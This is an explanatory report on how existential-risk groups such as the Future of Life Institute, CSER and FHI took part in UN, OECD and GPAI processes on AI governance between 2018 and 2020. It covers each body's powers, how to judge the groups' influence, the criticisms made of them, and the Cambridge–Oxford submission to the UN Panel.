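# Existential-risk groups in UN and OECD processes on artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

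## The three processes and what each could decide

Between 2018 and 2020, governments began to set down shared positions on artificial intelligence (AI) in several international bodies. The United Nations Secretary-General convened a panel on digital technology and then published his own plan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 36 mostly wealthy countries that coordinate economic policy, adopted a set of AI principles. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) with thirteen other founding members.

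Each of these bodies invited contributions from outside government. Contributors included organisations that work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as the Future of Life Institute in the United States and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. What these groups could achieve depended on what each body had the power to adopt and on who inside it wrote the text.

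### What the Secretary-General could issue

Chapter XV of the UN Charter, which covers the UN's staff, makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". He reports every year to the General Assembly, where all member states sit, and may warn the Security Council of threats to peace. The chapter gives him no power to make rules for states. It also forbids him and his staff to take instructions from any government or outside authority, so campaign groups could only advise him.

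The UN Secretary-General can convene people, write reports and organise his own staff, and António Guterres did all of this for digital technology. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) introduced twenty members under two co-chairs, the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba. The panel included ministers from Botswana, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, an executive from Google and the head of CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organisations. The announcement did not list an existential-risk group as the affiliation of any of the twenty. All served in a personal capacity, so the ministers did not speak for their governments. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference of the Panel* gave them nine months to produce a "high-level independent contribution to the broader public debate" and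 to support member states in their own consultations. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a history of the process, counts over 100 written contributions in response to the Panel's public call.

The Panel's June 2019 report included one recommendation on AI, numbered 3C. Guterres replied a year later in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), usually called the Roadmap. He could commit to action within the UN, and wrote that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology and establish an advisory body on AI, but he could only "call upon" governments to act.

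The General Assembly could have given both reports more weight, but it only took note of them. It did so in the preamble to *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development*, a resolution of 21 December 2020. The same resolution recalls that the Assembly had "endorsed" the results of two earlier UN summits on the information society, in 2003 and 2005. Diplomats choose between these verbs with care. Taking note of a report records that it exists and leaves every state free to disagree with it.

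### What the OECD Council could adopt

The OECD, unlike the Secretary-General, can bind its members. Under the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), every act of the organisation comes from its Council, where each member government has one vote. The Council may take decisions, which are binding, or make recommendations. Both normally require the mutual agreement of all members. A government that abstains does not block the text, but the text does not apply to it. One government can therefore block a phrase by objecting, so an outside group could get only what all 36 governments would let pass.

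For AI, the Council chose the weaker instrument, a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the five OECD AI Principles, on subjects from human rights to accountability. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment" that carries an expectation that adhering governments will do their best to implement it. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. An OECD official's slides for a conference in Mexico City, AISIS's *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019), give the number of adopting governments as 42, made up of the 36 members and six others.

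Shortly after the adoption, the OECD committee for digital policy agreed to set up a standing network of AI experts. The OECD later wrote terms of reference for the network, which describe its role as advisory and state that it cannot make official decisions.

### What a voluntary partnership could agree

Fourteen countries and the European Union created GPAI through a declaration, the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), not a treaty. They agreed to support the responsible development and use of AI in line with the values of the OECD Recommendation, and to "bridge the gap between theory and practice". The partnership grew out of a Canadian and French plan of June 2018 for an International Panel on AI, according to FCC Singapore's copy of the official release, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15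 Founding Members* (2020).

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which revised the original rules, membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI works on putting existing principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it stays out of national defence. A group could not get a new international rule on dangerous AI there, but could hope for a report, a tool or a practical recommendation. Experts took part as individuals, while a Council of member governments had the final say, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). More than 200 experts attended the first plenary, at GPAI's *Montreal Summit 2020*.

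Standards of this kind are called soft law. States agree on them and expect one another to follow them, but have no legal duty to do so. The Secretary-General had no power to make binding rules. The OECD had that power but did not use it for AI, and GPAI's members ruled out binding rules in their terms of reference.

Soft law can still spread from one body to another. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. A year later GPAI's founders took the OECD Recommendation as the statement of their shared values, and the partnership later required applicants to endorse them. Anyone who got a phrase into the OECD Principles in 2019 therefore had a good chance of seeing other bodies accept its substance with little further negotiation.

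### Timeline, July 2018 to December 2020

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2018 | The UN Secretary-General appoints the High-level Panel | United Nations |
| September 2018 | The OECD expert group starts work; the UN Panel meets for the first time, in New York | OECD, Digital Watch |
| October 2018 | The UN Panel opens its call for contributions | Digital Watch |
| December 2018 | Canada and France announce the mandate of their International Panel on AI, the forerunner of GPAI | FCC Singapore |
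| February 2019 | The OECD expert group finishes, after four meetings | OECD |
| 14–15 March 2019 | The OECD committee for digital policy approves a draft Recommendation | OECD |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation | OECD |
| 10 June 2019 | The UN Panel submits its report | United Nations |
| July 2019 | The OECD committee agrees to create its network of AI experts | OECD |
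| August 2019 | Leaders of the G7, seven large advanced economies, acknowledge the GPAI proposal at Biarritz | FCC Singapore |
| October 2019 | President Macron of France announces that the OECD will host GPAI's secretariat | FCC Singapore |
| Early 2020 | The OECD network meets for the first time | OECD |
| May 2020 | G7 ministers agree to launch GPAI | FCC Singapore |
| 11 June 2020 | The Secretary-General presents the Roadmap, dated 29 May | United Nations |
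| 15 June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI | *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* |
| 3–4 December 2020 | GPAI holds its first summit, online, with Canada as host | GPAI |

The OECD's experts had about five months, and its Council adopted a text three months after they finished. An organization that wanted to shape the principles from inside the expert group needed a seat by the autumn of 2018. The UN, by contrast, spent almost a year on further consultation between the Panel's report and the Roadmap.

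### Advising, drafting and adopting

Officials described all three processes as multi-stakeholder, a term for processes in which companies, academics, trade unions and civil society organisations take part alongside governments, usually without a vote on the outcome. The Roadmap calls the involvement of these other groups "essential" but keeps governments "at the centre". The General Assembly's resolution of December 2020 welcomes the groups' participation "within their respective roles and responsibilities", wording that lets governments keep the decision for themselves.

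"Participation" can mean advising, drafting or adopting. Advising means giving information or opinions to people who may ignore them, drafting means choosing the words of the text, and adopting means giving the text official standing.

Over fifty experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and universities discussed what the OECD's principles should cover and handed over a final document. The committee for digital policy then drew on that document to draft the Recommendation and consulted other parts of the OECD. The Council adopted the result. The experts had advised, and may well have supplied sentences that the committee kept, but they had no vote on the Recommendation.

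In these processes, outsiders came closest to equality with governments when the text committed governments to the least. At the UN, the Panel's members drafted their own report, and a civil society leader had the same standing as a minister, but no government had to act on the report. For the follow-up, the UN contacted its member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 sent feedback. It then formed round tables of experts, with "champions" coordinating and leading the discussion in each. The round tables advised, and the Secretary-General issued the Roadmap in his own name. GPAI's experts could write whole reports, though under the 2022 terms each report has to carry a notice stating whose views it represents.

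### Three grades of influence

A group could therefore take part in any of these processes without influencing the text. Evidence of influence comes in three grades, and much confusion comes from treating a lower grade as a higher one.

The lowest grade is participation. A membership list, a list of round-table participants or a submission on file proves only that a group had an opportunity, not that it affected the result. The UN and the OECD both published such lists.

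A textual match comes next, where the body adopted something that resembles what the group had asked for. The comparison has to use the wording of the time because the OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and 2024. The passage on safely overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems that risk undue harm took its present form in the 2024 revision. A reader who compared today's text with a 2018 proposal could easily credit the proposal's author with a sentence the Council adopted years later.

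The highest grade of evidence is a record that the text came from the group, such as a draft with the group's name next to a clause, minutes of the meeting that accepted its wording, or a statement by the person who wrote the passage. The group's own annual report does not qualify, because the group benefits from the claim, but it may lead to a document that qualifies.

In these years it was easy to find matches between what people had asked for and what official texts said. The Roadmap reported over 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles worldwide by 2020, and many called for similar things. Within three weeks in 2019, the OECD Council and the UN Panel each published a text in favour of explainable decisions and human accountability, so anyone who had already asked for either could find it in both texts.

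An invented case shows how little that proves. A port authority asks the public what rules should govern automatic cranes and receives forty letters. Thirty-one of them, from unions, insurers, crane makers and a small charity called the Farshore Trust, ask that a human operator be able to stop any crane at any time. The authority includes this requirement in its rules. Farshore then tells its donors that the authority has adopted its proposal, although thirty other letters made the same request.

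Suppose that an observer, before reading the rules, sees a 10 per cent chance that the authority is working from Farshore's letter. If it is, the clause is certain to appear. If it isn't, the clause still has a 90 per cent chance of appearing, because so many others want it. Finding the clause in the rules therefore raises the observer's estimate only to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11 per cent. Now suppose that Farshore alone had asked for something odd, such as a test of the stop button every nineteen days, and that this had only a 2 per cent chance of appearing without its letter. Finding that request in the rules would raise the estimate to about 85 per cent. A match on an odd request is strong evidence that the authority used the letter, though the authority and Farshore may both have copied an engineering manual.

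The test probably undercounts influence, because international bodies seldom keep the kind of record it requires. The Roadmap describes the round tables' contributions as "invaluable" but does not trace its passages to particular participants. The OECD network's later rules bar participants from disclosing discussions at expert meetings. The secretariat may publish summaries, but it may attribute remarks to individuals only with their consent. A group may also have kept a bad sentence out of a text, and comparing published wording would not reveal this. When the wording matches but there is no such record, influence remains possible but unproven.

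## Who the existential-risk groups were and why they took part

A request that few groups made is better evidence of influence when it appears in an adopted text than a request that many made. Tracing the influence of existential-risk groups therefore starts with identifying which organisations belonged to that category and what they asked for that few others did.

An existential-risk group is an organisation whose published main purpose includes reducing existential risk. This definition does not consider the private opinions of staff or whether the organisation supports long-termism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The two concerns often go together, but a person can want to prevent extinction without giving any special weight to the far future, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

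Many of the same people also speak of "global catastrophic risk", a wider term. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critical study of the field, explains that definitions of this term tend to focus on a large loss of life, such as a tenth of the world's population. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. The Black Death usually counts as a global catastrophe, though humanity recovered from it.

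### Three clear members

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014 whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, is clearly an existential-risk group. Lucas Perry, who hosted its podcast episode *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020), said FLI was particularly interested in threats from powerful AI "that could lead to the extinction of life".

FLI had little money in these years. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives its 2020 revenue as $482,479 and its spending as $468,809. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave it $250,000 for general support in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. The last grant, which equals more than a third of FLI's 2020 revenue, was intended to support educational materials about the risks of advanced AI. In 2021 FLI's revenue was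 $549.5 million, over a thousand times the 2020 figure. By 2024 it had fallen to $21.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a record of its tax filings. FLI was a much smaller organisation at the UN in 2019 than when it published its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models.

Jared Brown, senior adviser for government affairs at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also advised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy specialist at FLI, was also a research fellow at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

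The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER (2020) reported that it studied risks that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction". AI was one of its four research areas, alongside biological risks, extreme environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risks. Between May and September 2020 it took on six researchers, two of whom worked on AI governance and policy. In the same months it published advice on how militaries should buy AI systems and on the European Commission's plan to have independent centres test high-risk AI. Its summaries of both submissions cover only systems that governments were already buying or preparing to regulate, and do not mention extinction.

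The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI did most of its policy work. Cremer and Kemp report that FHI received more than $14 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk. The governance centre became independent of Oxford in 2021, and the university closed FHI in 2024.

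Researchers moved between the two universities. In 2019, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues sent the UN their advice in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, which Matthijs Maas signed for FHI and Zoe Cremer for CSER. By 2021, Maas was at CSER and Cremer was at FHI. A list of signatories that includes both centres may therefore reflect one small circle of colleagues rather than two independent groups that reached the same view.

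### Six hard cases

The Future Society, a non-profit that began at Harvard's Kennedy School with a programme called the AI Initiative, worked on AI governance in general. It organised a Global Governance of AI Forum and, in June 2018, a meeting of Chinese and American technology people. Preventing extinction was not its stated purpose, but its Brussels representative, the economist Nicolas Moës, told the FLI podcast that he would work "double full time" on policy for the long-term risks of AI if he could. The Future Society later worked for GPAI, so whether existential-risk groups were close to the centre of that partnership depends on whether The Future Society is counted as one.

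The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley presents the same difficulty because of its founder, Stuart Russell. The center, which *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2016, did technical research on how to build AI systems that reliably serve human interests, and Open Philanthropy was a leading funder. Russell warned of catastrophe from advanced AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An international body that invited him was inviting both a distinguished computer scientist and a prominent voice on existential risk.

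AI Impacts was a small group of researchers in Berkeley who tried to forecast AI progress. Their best-known work was a survey that asked machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people. The group worked on forecasting rather than reducing risk, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which housed it, existed to make advanced AI safe. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, which the Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy founded with his own money, aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks by improving global governance. It counts as an existential-risk group if the term includes any risk that could kill a tenth of humanity.

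OpenAI and DeepMind were in a different position because they built the technology. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It also warned of a race that would leave too little time for safety. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned and funded DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind both employed researchers who worried about extinction, and both had commercial reasons to care what governments wrote about AI.

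| Organisation | Main purpose, 2018–2020 | Money and people | Existential-risk group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Reducing extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons | About $469,000 spent in 2020 | Yes |
| CSER | Studying and reducing risks of collapse or extinction | Cambridge centre; six researchers joined in mid-2020 | Yes |
| FHI, with the Centre for the Governance of AI | Research on humanity's long-term prospects | Oxford institute; Open Philanthropy and Musk among its donors | Yes |
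| Global Challenges Foundation | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Its founder's fortune | On the wider definition of risk |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting AI progress | A handful of researchers | Through its host |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Technical research on beneficial AI | Berkeley academics under Russell | Through its founder's views |
| The Future Society | AI governance in general | Small non-profit | Through the views of some staff |
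| OpenAI | Building AGI that benefits humanity | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 | No |
| DeepMind | Building general AI | Alphabet subsidiary | No |

Under a strict definition, which counts only organisations whose published aims concern existential risk, there were three. Including global catastrophic risk brings the count to four, and adding organisations whose hosts, founders or staff worried about extinction brings it to seven. The two companies bring it to nine. The choice of definition can therefore triple the count and make long-termists seem either widespread or scarce in these processes. The strict count is the better basis for judging influence because anyone can check published aims, but it misses individuals such as Russell and Moës, who have to be considered one by one.

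### What such a group wanted a text to contain

In 2017 FLI held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants developed 23 principles for the field. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others among the signatories. The first 18 principles cover research culture, safety, privacy, human control and similar subjects. The last five stand under the heading "Longer-term Issues":

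- **19, capability caution.** As there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **20, importance.** Advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- **21, risks.** Planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of the risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks".
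- **22, recursive self-improvement.** Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number need strict safety and control measures.
- **23, common good.** Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

These five principles are the closest thing to a written standard for what an existential-risk group wanted said in 2018. Many organisations asked for safe AI, which principle 6 covers. Hardly anyone outside this circle asked governments for special controls on self-improving machines, so that is the request to look for in the OECD and UN texts.

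The five principles were also mild. They contain no ban or treaty, and principle 23 is written on the assumption that someone may build superintelligence. FLI later took a harder public position, and in 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

Brown, an FLI adviser, said on the podcast that people could see the Asilomar principles "replicated and informing" many later sets of principles. A resolution the California legislature passed in 2018 is firmer evidence of their influence, because it reprints all 23 principles and names their origin.

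### Early rules persist, but so does vague wording

Brown and Moës argued for joining policy work that did not address extinction. Moës thought it "still too early" and politically unfeasible to discuss AGI in policy discussions in Brussels, but he still wanted people who worried about AGI to take part in them.

Brown said that governments revisit a subject only once every five or perhaps ten years, so a brilliant idea that arrives three years late would miss its chance. Moës added that officials who do return to a subject copy the old text. Anyone who gets robustness or corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction) into a law today has some chance of seeing it in the next version, even if they have no influence by then. Countries also copy one another. Moës said that legislators from Brazil, Japan and India had come to the European Commission to study its data protection law,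 and that many legislators had used the OECD's earlier privacy principles as their reference point. For this to help with future AI, the wording has to suit systems that do not yet exist, which Brown called keeping it "evergreen".

Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, reached a similar view with Maas. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they argued that a new policy field is flexible at first, but that its framings and interests become harder to change. They expected rival framings, such as an arms race between nations, to take hold if people who wanted AI to be beneficial did not act first.

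The words that persist are the ones everyone could accept, and they do not convey the groups' message. An official who reads in 2030 that AI should be "robust" will not see any reference to extinction. Stix and Maas concede that a careless agreement may settle on broad values such as "responsible AI development", which cover up disagreement without requiring anyone to do anything. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" result and advise tying agreements to concrete policies, such as certification with named safety tests. The OECD's principles contain no such tests.

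Later events support only part of the argument. The OECD's revisions of 2023 and 2024 gave a group that had missed the first round another chance within five years, but the revised text kept the five principles of 2019 as its framework. The early wording lasted, though it did not shut out later participants as firmly as Moës feared. Soft law is easier to amend than the binding European legislation he mostly had in mind.

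There is also evidence that groups lose less than it seems by leaving extinction out of their message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. However, their respondents were members of the public in 2025, not diplomats in 2019, and several of the researchers worked for organisations with a stake in how people talk about AI.

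### Shared remedies and the fight for attention

Much of the case for taking part rests on the claim that the same measures help with harms today and catastrophes later. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers were wrong to treat the two as separate. They thought policies and collaborations on present problems could affect long-term outcomes, and people working on present problems could use forecasting by those focused on the long term. The 2019 advice to the UN cites them, and Kemp and colleagues call the two sets of challenges "intricately intertwined".

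In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) named three measures that serve both camps: changing norms among AI researchers, supporting technical work on safer design, and backing policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI. Brown gave a broader reason, asking listeners to compare AGI arriving during a world war with AGI arriving after governments had agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. He argued that the second world would manage better, even though a weapons treaty is not about AGI.

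Stix and Maas explain how people who disagree about the reasons for a policy could still work together. They borrow a concept from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties agree on what to do and set aside why. The method suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute cannot be settled soon. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies accepted.

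People with different concerns about AI can support the same policies. One person may want rules on publishing dangerous research because criminals could use it now, and another because it could speed the arrival of uncontrollable systems. Stix and Maas make the same point about limits on military AI, action against AI-made disinformation, and restrictions on tools that let authorities steer what citizens see and think.

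Their historical evidence is weaker. A public quarrel in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for genetic engineering had far more success with policymakers, as did the scientists who united against missile defence before the 1972 treaty that limited it. Three cases cannot show that unity caused the success, because easier problems may produce both unity and good policy.

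Stix and Maas also admit that some projects matter to only one camp. A rule against biased hiring software, for example, would do little about AI systems that rewrite themselves, the subject of Asilomar principle 22. The claim that the same remedies serve both camps is strongest for institutions and research norms, and weakest for measures that only existential-risk groups wanted.

Critics complain more bluntly that talk of extinction takes attention from people AI is already harming. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Bailey and Schneider's *The real long-term dangers of AI* reports a stronger charge, that long-termists, together with large technology companies, distract regulators from matters such as data privacy. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*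 (2025), by the campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch, accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects AGI as the only focus when capable systems already need governing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes said in a University of Zurich release (2025) that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

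That result answers the complaint for newspaper readers, who can worry about two things at once, but an expert group has a fixed number of seats and perhaps four meetings. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge of dilution, because a group that kept extinction out of its submissions, as Moës advised, could hardly have distracted officials with it. The more likely harm in 2018–2020 was that an existential-risk group took a seat that a privacy or labour organisation could have used.

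### Contacts carry over, and so does the guest list

Moës's other reason was that regulators listen to advisers they have known for years. In Brussels, he said, everybody already knew each other, and they were not especially interested in outside views. Someone with no policy record who arrived when AGI was near would face rivals with 10 to 20 years' experience, and "you cannot just walk in and claim authority". An adviser who talked only about AGI would seem irrelevant and receive fewer invitations, so the number of experienced people who cared about it would grow more slowly. He therefore recommended gaining policy experience by working on fairness, liability and transparency.

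He meant that remark as a reason to hurry, but it is close to what critics object to. If contacts carry over, whoever gets in first keeps an advantage, and the people who could get in first were not representative of humanity. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in two senses: its members are not representative of the population, and its main centres are clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from a few very rich donors. When they republished the paper in 2024, they added that the field's dominant outlook matches the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

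They call that outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and define it as the belief that the future could hold enormous value if humanity develops its technology to the full, that missing this future would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today therefore have an overwhelming duty to secure it. Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories behind the approach. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, whose members favour using technology to transform human beings, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

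Defenders can reply that these people were scholars and advisers, and that governments made the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars sought influence and were getting it, and they mention that a UN Secretary-General's report had referred to "existential risks". That shows at most that the report and the field used the same term. Critics who want to show that the field is powerful can overrate its influence as easily as its fundraisers can.

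A better reply is that the case for avoiding extinction does not depend on the disputed beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept this, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause, not because billions of people would never be born. People do not agree about which other outcomes would be catastrophes. Some would regard a future without further technological progress as one, and others would welcome it. A group could therefore claim to speak for a very broad interest at the UN if it spoke only about extinction, but not if it spoke about humanity's "potential". People also disagree about which risks are worth taking to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp object, for instance, that the philosopher Toby Ord recommends research into safe AGI instead of delaying AGI or putting it under democratic control.

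The existential-risk groups could partly answer the criticism that they were Western. A paper that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed in 2020 discusses mistrust between East Asia on one side and Europe and North America on the other. It argues that misunderstanding does more damage than real disagreement over values, and recommends translating key documents and exchanging researchers. It covers Africa, Latin America and South Asia in less depth.

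Émile Torres, a philosopher who had earlier written on existential risk from inside the field, attacked the arithmetic of long-termism in a series of essays from 2021. Cremer and Kemp report one low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ lives on average, or ten million. Torres argued that anyone who accepts this calculation could use it to justify terrible harm to people alive today. Cremer and Kemp share the worry and point to an essay in which Bostrom discusses extreme surveillance and policing as a way to prevent catastrophe.

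Ord and William MacAskill, two of the best-known advocates of long-termism, reply that concern for the future does not justify violating people's rights. Many others who fear extinction reject the arithmetic because they do not count possible people as equal to living ones. The groups did not need the arithmetic for their work with governments. The 2019 advice to the UN, which Cremer and Kemp helped write, is based on the dangers of AI to present and future societies.

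One line of criticism supports taking part. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, presents the philosopher Hannah Arendt as thinking that people could not permanently remove the risks they pose to one another, and that attempts to do so lead towards genocide. On this reading, they could only build durable public institutions and pursue long-term goods together. Someone who accepts this view and distrusts Bostrom's project would still have reason to want existential-risk groups to argue their case in a UN consultation, where others could contradict them.

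## Written advice to the UN High-level Panel

Answering a public call for contributions is the easiest way to take part in an international process, because nobody selects the people who write in. The High-level Panel kept its call open from October 2018 to January 2019. In its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, it counted 167 submissions and said it had engaged with more than 4,000 people in all.

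The Panel's call for contributions was about digital cooperation in general. According to GPD (2018), a human rights organisation that responded, the call covered three subjects: the values and principles behind such cooperation, ways to make it more inclusive and effective, and improvements in "key issue areas". Anyone who wanted to raise AI had to do so under one of these. According to Digital Watch, the Panel tried to answer every contribution and gave updates in online town halls on the first Monday of each month.

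Submitting a paper did not entitle a group to attend the Panel's meetings. Members first met in New York, then in Geneva in January 2019 and in Helsinki in April. In Geneva they were already looking for recommendations under the themes of values and principles, digital public goods, and safety and security. A paper that arrived as the call closed could still affect the wording, but by then it was late to propose AI as a separate theme.

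### Who sat on the Panel

Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired the Panel, and none of its members came from an existential-risk group. Even if DeepMind counts as one, the closest link was Vinton Cerf, a vice president of its sister company Google. Members with first-hand knowledge of AI included Edson Prestes, a professor of informatics in Brazil, and Kira Radinsky, director of data science at eBay.

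Some submitters, unlike the existential-risk groups, had a colleague on the Panel. The Web Foundation, which campaigns for an open web, employed the Panel member Nanjira Sambuli. It said afterwards that the Panel had heard its voice and considered its submission. The foundation had an interest in saying so, and nobody could separate the effect of its submission from the effect of Sambuli's membership.

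Jovan Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill ran the Panel's secretariat as executive directors. Kurbalija had founded DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats. Gill, an Indian diplomat, had chaired the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, experience relevant to the Panel's best-known sentence about AI.

### The problems in the CSER and FHI paper

Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer, for CSER, wrote the Cambridge and Oxford submission with Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Jade Leung, for FHI. The University of Copenhagen's entry for the paper dates it to 1 February 2019, and CSER published it on 26 February as *A Proposal for International AI Governance*. Both dates fall after the call had closed, though authors often publish a submission some time after sending it. The reference list includes several works from 2019, so Kemp and his colleagues probably finished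 the paper in January at the earliest.

Kemp and colleagues grouped the problems of AI by when the underlying capability would exist. "Near-term" meant that the capability already existed or would within five years. Under that heading they listed concerns that almost any digital rights organisation could have endorsed: human oversight of AI in weapons, decision support and infrastructure, bias, transparency, cybercrime, cyberwarfare, self-driving vehicles, surveillance, and "computational propaganda", the use of software to manipulate public opinion.

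Their long-term list has three entries. Mass unemployment could widen inequality and unsettle politics at home and abroad. Military AI could upset the balance of forces, or leave states unsure of their relative strength and so more likely to miscalculate. The third is high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as an unaided AI system that performs as well as an average person on most tests of cognitive skill and most economically relevant tasks. If such a system did not share the values of wider society, they wrote, "it could cause catastrophic damage either by accident or strategic misuse".

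That sentence is the paper's only mention of the danger that the two centres existed to study. The word "extinction" does not appear, and "existential" appears only in the name of a centre. The paper does add that long-term effects "could dwarf other concerns".

The concern also appears, less obviously, in the proposal by Kemp and colleagues for an international panel to study the future capabilities of AI "across a range of cognitive domain and economic tasks". This wording nearly matches their earlier definition of high-level machine intelligence. The panel would therefore be measuring how close such a system was, whether or not any government was worried about it.

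### What the authors wanted the UN to build

On values, the submission asked the Panel to compile and sort existing AI principles, then examine where they conflict. For example, a bank might be able to fully explain why it refused a loan only by revealing data about its other customers. The submission offered no list of its own. It said that governments, companies and researchers had already written more than a dozen sets of principles, most of which agreed on the common good, avoidance of harm, fairness, privacy and autonomy. It also suggested adopting the "polluter pays" rule from environmental law, so that whoever creates a harm with AI bears the cost.

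Their main proposal was a dedicated international regime for AI, anchored in the UN. They left its legal form open. It could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization, or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme. Whatever its form, they gave it four objectives:

- **Coordination.** It should coordinate and speed up AI work under existing treaties and organisations.
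- **Comprehensive coverage.** It should fill gaps in international governance, such as surveillance technology, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making.
- **Cooperation over competition.** It should encourage AI groups to work together on projects for the public good.
- **Collective benefit.** It should see that people develop AI responsibly and share its benefits fairly.

None of the four mentions catastrophe, although someone who feared a careless race to powerful AI would also ask for cooperation between AI groups.

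The authors then described three components from which governments could assemble the regime. One was a coordinator of international AI law. Rules affecting AI were already developing separately under the International Maritime Organization, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and personal data, among others, each with its own members and purpose. The coordinator would keep these efforts consistent and prompt states to negotiate treaties on neglected subjects. As a precedent, the authors cited the UN Environment Programme, which helped bring about the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

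Another proposal was an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, a name that recalls the UN's climate panel. It would measure progress, forecast effects on employment and other matters, and publish an assessment every three years, with quicker reports on special subjects. The advice supported the Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI, but recommended that, if it succeeded, it become fully intergovernmental and cover subjects it had left out, such as weapons control. The UN had no scientific panel of its own on AI until 2026. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) discusses the preliminary report that panel issued that year.

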